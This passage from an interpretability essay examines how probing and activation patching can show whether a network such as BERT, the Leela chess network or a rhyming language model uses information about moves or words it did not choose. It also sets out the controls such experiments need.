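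Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had already been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to 60–63%, even though the training data contained all tenses. Similarly, because knowing where a capture leads is often useful, a chess network might compute it in every position, including those where the result has no effect on its move.

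In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) deleted information from the activations of BERT, a language model, to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe to read a property from the last layer and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated this with new probes on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

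| Property | Probe accuracy | Words right, intact | Words right, property removed | Words right, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 94.0% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probe could detect all three properties, but only removing part of speech made BERT's predictions worse. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property hurt BERT's predictions.

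This doesn't show that BERT never uses phrase boundaries. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used them. The input in this test also included the word BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid that word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by between 0.8 and 1.5 percentage points. A test of whether a model uses some information therefore applies only to the part of the network and the kind of input tested.

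In puzzles where five moves in a row land on different squares, Cruz trained probes on Leela that found the squares of both players' moves with high accuracy. But patching the squares of the opponent's moves had no significant direct effect on Leela's first move in any group of puzzles. Leela may use this information in a way that the patching didn't detect, or not use it at all.

Showing that an agent considered an alternative therefore requires an intervention. Patching can target the representation of the alternative more narrowly than the altered mazes described earlier, which change the input.

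### How to patch an option the network didn't choose

Let A and B be two possible first moves. Each has its own continuation, with a reply by the opponent and then a third move by the player. A researcher can test whether the network uses information about B's continuation as follows:

1. Find a position in which the network gives both A and B a substantial probability.
2. Force each first move in turn, let the network choose the next two moves, and write down where they land.
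3. Make a corrupted copy of the board in which A and B are both still legal but much less attractive.
4. Run the network on both boards. Save the activations from the corrupted one.
5. Run the original board again. At one layer, replace the activations of B's third-move square with those from the corrupted board.
6. Record the log-odds of A and B, and compare them with those from the run without a patch.
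7. Repeat for the other squares and layers.

The continuation in step 2 is a label from a forced move, so the network may not have computed it before it chose. The patch in step 5 tests whether it had, because the patch changes the single pass in which the network chooses between A and B. If the patch affects B's score, information at that square was already influencing how the network assessed B.

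To find the corrupted board, Cruz follows a procedure from the earlier work on Leela. It tries many small changes, such as adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece to an empty square. It keeps those that make the position slightly worse and the original best move much less likely, without changing the network's probabilities for other moves too much. It then picks the change that least affects the move probabilities of a weaker network, which favours changes whose effects take some skill to see.

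When a position has two candidate moves, A and B, the change to the board has to disrupt the continuations of both. If an extra pawn spoils A's continuation but doesn't affect B's, the activations at B's third-move square may be nearly the same on both boards. Patching those activations would then have little effect, even if Leela had worked out B's continuation in full.

The effect of patching a square also depends on the layer. In early layers, patching the square with the added or moved piece has the largest effect, because information about that piece hasn't yet spread to other squares. In the last layers, patching the square where the first move lands has the largest effect. Patching the squares of later moves has its clearest effects in the middle layers.

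### Puzzles with two candidate moves

Cruz started with 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles and kept those that met many conditions. Leela had to give each of the two first moves a probability of at least 0.3. After either one, it had to give the expected reply and then the expected third move at least 0.7 each. One of the two lines had to be the puzzle's solution, which had to be three moves long and not end in checkmate. The squares of the two first moves and the two third moves all had to be different, so that a patch to one square affected only one of these moves.

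Only 609 puzzles remained. Cruz sorted them by which moves land on the same square and plotted results for four groups, which contained 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles.

Patching B's first-move square consistently raised the log-odds of A, and patching A's raised the log-odds of B. We would expect this even from a network that doesn't look ahead, because the score of a move depends directly on the activations of the square where it lands.

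The third-move squares provide better evidence. Patching B's third-move square often raised the log-odds of A, and patching A's often raised those of B. No piece goes to B's third-move square on the first move of either line, so the information must have travelled from there to other squares. The effects varied between groups and were smaller than in puzzles with one clear solution, which Cruz attributes largely to the probability being split between the two lines. Cruz doesn't report a comparison with decoy squares, such as squares where the same piece could go on the third move without any benefit.

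Cruz also examined attention head L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), which Jenner and colleagues had found to carry information from the third move's square back to the first's. Cruz set individual connections in this head to zero and measured the effect on each first move. The head appeared to carry information from the third-move square to the first-move square within each line, A and B, with no significant transfer between the two lines.

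This suggests that Leela evaluates each move separately, at least in this head. It might compare the moves only at the end, when the softmax turns their scores into probabilities. That would still count as considering B, as long as information about B's continuation affected B's score and that score affected the choice.

The one exception is in positions that Cruz made by hand, because the Lichess collection seemed to have no puzzles in which Leela's top two moves both led to a quick checkmate through a particular pattern of captures. In these positions, L12H12 also connected the third-move square of one line with the first-move square of the other, which might be a sign of direct comparison. But Leela may never have encountered such positions in training, and it sometimes played neither checkmate, so its behaviour there may not be typical.

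In ten other puzzles, two different third moves gave checkmate after the same first two moves. In the example with the strongest effect, information from both third-move squares supported the same first move. An unplayed continuation can therefore support the chosen move instead of competing with it.

### Why A rises when B falls

When a patch lowers B's score, A's probability rises even if nothing about A has changed. Suppose A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a patch cuts B to 0.2. If the patch leaves the scores of A and C alone, they share the remaining 0.8 in their original ratio of five to one:

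$$p_A' = p_A \cdot \frac{1 - p_B'}{1 - p_B} = 0.5 \times \frac{0.8}{0.6} \approx 0.667.$$

The log-odds of A rise from 0 to 0.69. For comparison, the largest effect Cruz found from patching a single attention head in ordinary three-move puzzles was a drop of 0.73. So renormalisation alone can produce what looks like a substantial effect.

The next table adds a made-up case in which the patch also changes A's score relative to C's.

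| | Before the patch | Only B's score falls | A's score also rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.72 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.133 | 0.08 |
| A divided by C | 5 | 5 | 9 |

A rises in both cases, but its ratio to C changes only in the second. This is because the logarithm of the ratio equals the difference between the raw scores (logits) that the network gives the two moves, and B's score cancels out:

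$$\log \frac{p_A}{p_C} = z_A - z_C.$$

Researchers should therefore report the raw scores, or the ratio of A to C, along with the log-odds. C has to be a move that the patch is unlikely to affect directly, so it shouldn't start or end on the patched square. Several such moves are better than one, since the patch might change the score of any one of them.

The log-odds of B don't have this problem. In the middle column, they fall by 0.98, which is exactly how much B's raw score fell. A researcher who wants to know whether the network used information about B's continuation should therefore look first at B itself:

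| After patching B's third-move square | B relative to C | A relative to C |
|---|---|---|
| The network used the information to score B | Falls | No change |
| It also used the information to score A | Falls | Rises |
| The square matters to both moves | Falls | Falls |
| The patch detected no use | No change | No change |

Cruz emphasises the rise in A's probability, but this is weak evidence that the network compares the two continuations. A's probability can rise just because B's falls, and B had at least 0.3 to lose. Cruz also reports that corrupting squares in one line often led Leela to pick the other. These results suggest that information at B's third-move square supported B, but they don't show whether B's continuation affected A's raw score.

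### Close decisions and rejected moves

Leela hasn't really rejected a move if it gives that move a probability of 0.3 or more. Each Lichess puzzle has a single winning move, so at most one of the two lines in Cruz's puzzles wins, but Leela hadn't clearly separated them. If it sampled moves according to its probabilities, it would often play either one. The results therefore provide little evidence about a move that the network examined and gave a probability of 0.02.

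The direction of the patch is also a problem, because lowering B can't change Leela's move if Leela always plays its top move and A is on top. To show that information about B affected the choice, a researcher has to change that information in B's favour and see whether Leela switches. A small change might be enough in a close decision, but if A has 0.90 and B has 0.02, B's score has to rise by about 3.8 relative to A's to draw level, since the natural logarithm of 0.90/0.02 is about 3.8.

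Cruz's corrupted boards can't test this, because they all make both moves less attractive. They can reveal information that supports a move, such as a strong follow-up. A network that rejects a tempting sacrifice would instead have information against the sacrifice, such as a quiet reply that refutes it. Removing that information should make the network more likely to choose the sacrifice.

A researcher could test for this with pairs of boards that differ by one defending piece. On the first board, a reply refutes the sacrifice, and Leela gives the sacrifice a low probability. On the second, the defending piece stands elsewhere, and the sacrifice wins. The researcher would run Leela on the first board and patch in the second board's activations at the square where the refuting reply lands. If the sacrifice's probability rose relative to unrelated moves, information about the refutation had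 been lowering it, and if the sacrifice became the top move, that information had determined which move Leela chose.

The patch should leave out the square where the defender stands on the first board. Replacing the activations there, especially in an early layer, amounts to taking the piece off the board. Leela would then prefer the sacrifice for the same reason it does on the second board, whether or not it had computed the refutation on the first.

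The crucial square in this test belongs to an opponent's move, and Cruz found no clear effect from patching such squares. But the puzzles in Cruz's tests had replies that even a weaker network could predict with at least 70% confidence. Jenner and colleagues had chosen them that way to study the player's own moves. Information about the opponent's reply might matter more in positions where the refutation is hard to find.

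Cruz's results for L12H12 are a little more relevant to rejected moves. When a puzzle's solution led to checkmate but wasn't Leela's first choice, L12H12 still mainly connected the solution's squares. Like the forgotten puzzles described earlier, these are wins that Leela missed, so they don't show what happens when a network rejects a bad move for a good reason.

### Patches that cause damage

A patched network has activations for one square from one board and for the other 63 squares from another, a combination that might never occur in normal play. If B's probability falls, the network may have lost information about B, or the mixture may have disrupted its calculations.

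The random-direction control in *Amnesic Probing* shows how large this kind of damage can be. To remove grammatical links between words, Elazar and colleagues had to delete 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations, which cut its accuracy at predicting words from 94% to 7%. Deleting 738 random directions cut it to 12%, so nearly all the damage came from the number of directions removed. In the part-of-speech experiment, random deletion did little harm.

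The equivalent control for a chess network is a patch of about the same size at a square that neither continuation uses, or a patch from a board with an irrelevant change. If B's probability falls just as much after these patches, the original result means little. A researcher can also check which moves gain the probability that B loses. If it spreads over many poor moves, the patch looks more likely to have damaged the network's processing than to have removed one reason to play B.

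### Patches that have no effect

The network may have used B even if a patch has no effect. The backup components mentioned earlier may compensate for the patch, or several parts of the network may process B, so patching only one of them may change nothing.

Ma and Rui found a clear example in Gemma-3-27B, the language model in their study that relied on information about a coming rhyme at the line break. They gave it the first line of a couplet and replaced all the activations in one layer at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. Up to 63% of the completed couplets then used the other rhyme. When they looked for the attention heads responsible, replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect. Replacing three of the most likely heads together had almost no effect, but replacing five switched 46% of the couplets to the other rhyme.

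Later layers can also undo a small change. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) edited facts stored in two small language models, for example to make a model answer "Berlin" instead of "Paris". Edits below a certain size mostly disappeared within one or two layers. The paper found no such threshold for edits to planned rhymes, so the risk depends on the kind of information the researcher changes.

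A researcher could guard against both problems by patching all of B's squares at once, over several layers. The same patches on A's squares would serve as a positive control. If patching A's third-move square has no effect on A, the method isn't sensitive enough in that position for a null result on B to be informative.

### Suppressing a planned word

Rhyming couplets allow a similar experiment with language models, because several words could end the second line. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) tests how far an earlier result on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku generalises. In the earlier experiment, the first line ended with "grab it", and the model normally ended the second with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the researchers found active features (patterns in the activations that correspond to particular concepts) for both "rabbit" and "habit".

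When the researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead, so "habit" was already represented. But this doesn't show that "habit" affected the original choice of "rabbit", because suppressing the leading word lets the runner-up replace it, just as A rises when a patch lowers B. A more direct test would suppress only "habit" and compare "rabbit" with a third possible rhyme.

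In another version, the researchers suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. The model then tended to end the line with "green". When they added planned words to a sample of 25 poems, 70% of the lines ended with the added word. Because the researchers supplied the replacement, the result shows that the model can use a planned word, but not that it had been considering that word. The edits that steered the Sokoban agent onto a longer route have the same limitation.

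In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin tried to reproduce the effect in four much smaller open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one poem, the natural rhymes were words like "out" and "shout". Jacopin suppressed the features for these words and added a feature for a word with a different rhyme. In two of the seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme, this raised that word's probability from about one in a million or less to 0.48 in one and 0.85 in the other. Both the suppressed and the added features had been inactive at the place where the edit worked. So the edit had no active plan to suppress there, and those features showed no sign that the model had represented the replacement.

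The edit worked only at the end of the prompt, just before the rhyming word. Random features also had their largest effects there, although in these two cases the effects were at least hundreds of times smaller. The edit therefore seems to work there because that position is close to the output. At the line break, the added word usually became the first word of the next line and the rhyme didn't change. Jacopin also replaced every layer's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement.

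These small models may represent the coming rhyme elsewhere. Ma and Rui found that most of the models they tested relied on the last word of the first line throughout. In such a model, patching the line break would have little effect, but patching that earlier word would have a larger one.

When an edit makes a model drop its original choice, the replacement is sometimes only a default. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". Models that got the article right had active features for "accountant" before they wrote "an". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, but the same kind of edit had almost no effect when the correct article was "a". The obvious replacement for "an" is "a", which is more common in English and which the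 smallest models always chose, so a model can default to "a" without having planned and rejected a different noun.

To distinguish a rejected plan from a default, a researcher has to look at the replacement before making the edit. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a method that could help. The method finds a direction in the activations for each word that the model might later use. Researchers can read how strongly two words are present, swap their strengths and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of a sport and then name it, and the swap changed its answer from "soccer" to "rugby".

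The researchers chose replacements from outside the model's ten most likely answers, so these swaps mostly show what the model does with a word they inserted. The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that a similar swap redirected a planned rhyme. To study an alternative the model had represented on its own, a researcher could pick a word that the method already detects and remove only that word. If this raises the chosen word's score relative to unrelated words more than removing a decoy of similar strength does, the alternative had been affecting that score. To show that the alternative affected the choice, the researcher would need cases where removing it changed the model's answer.
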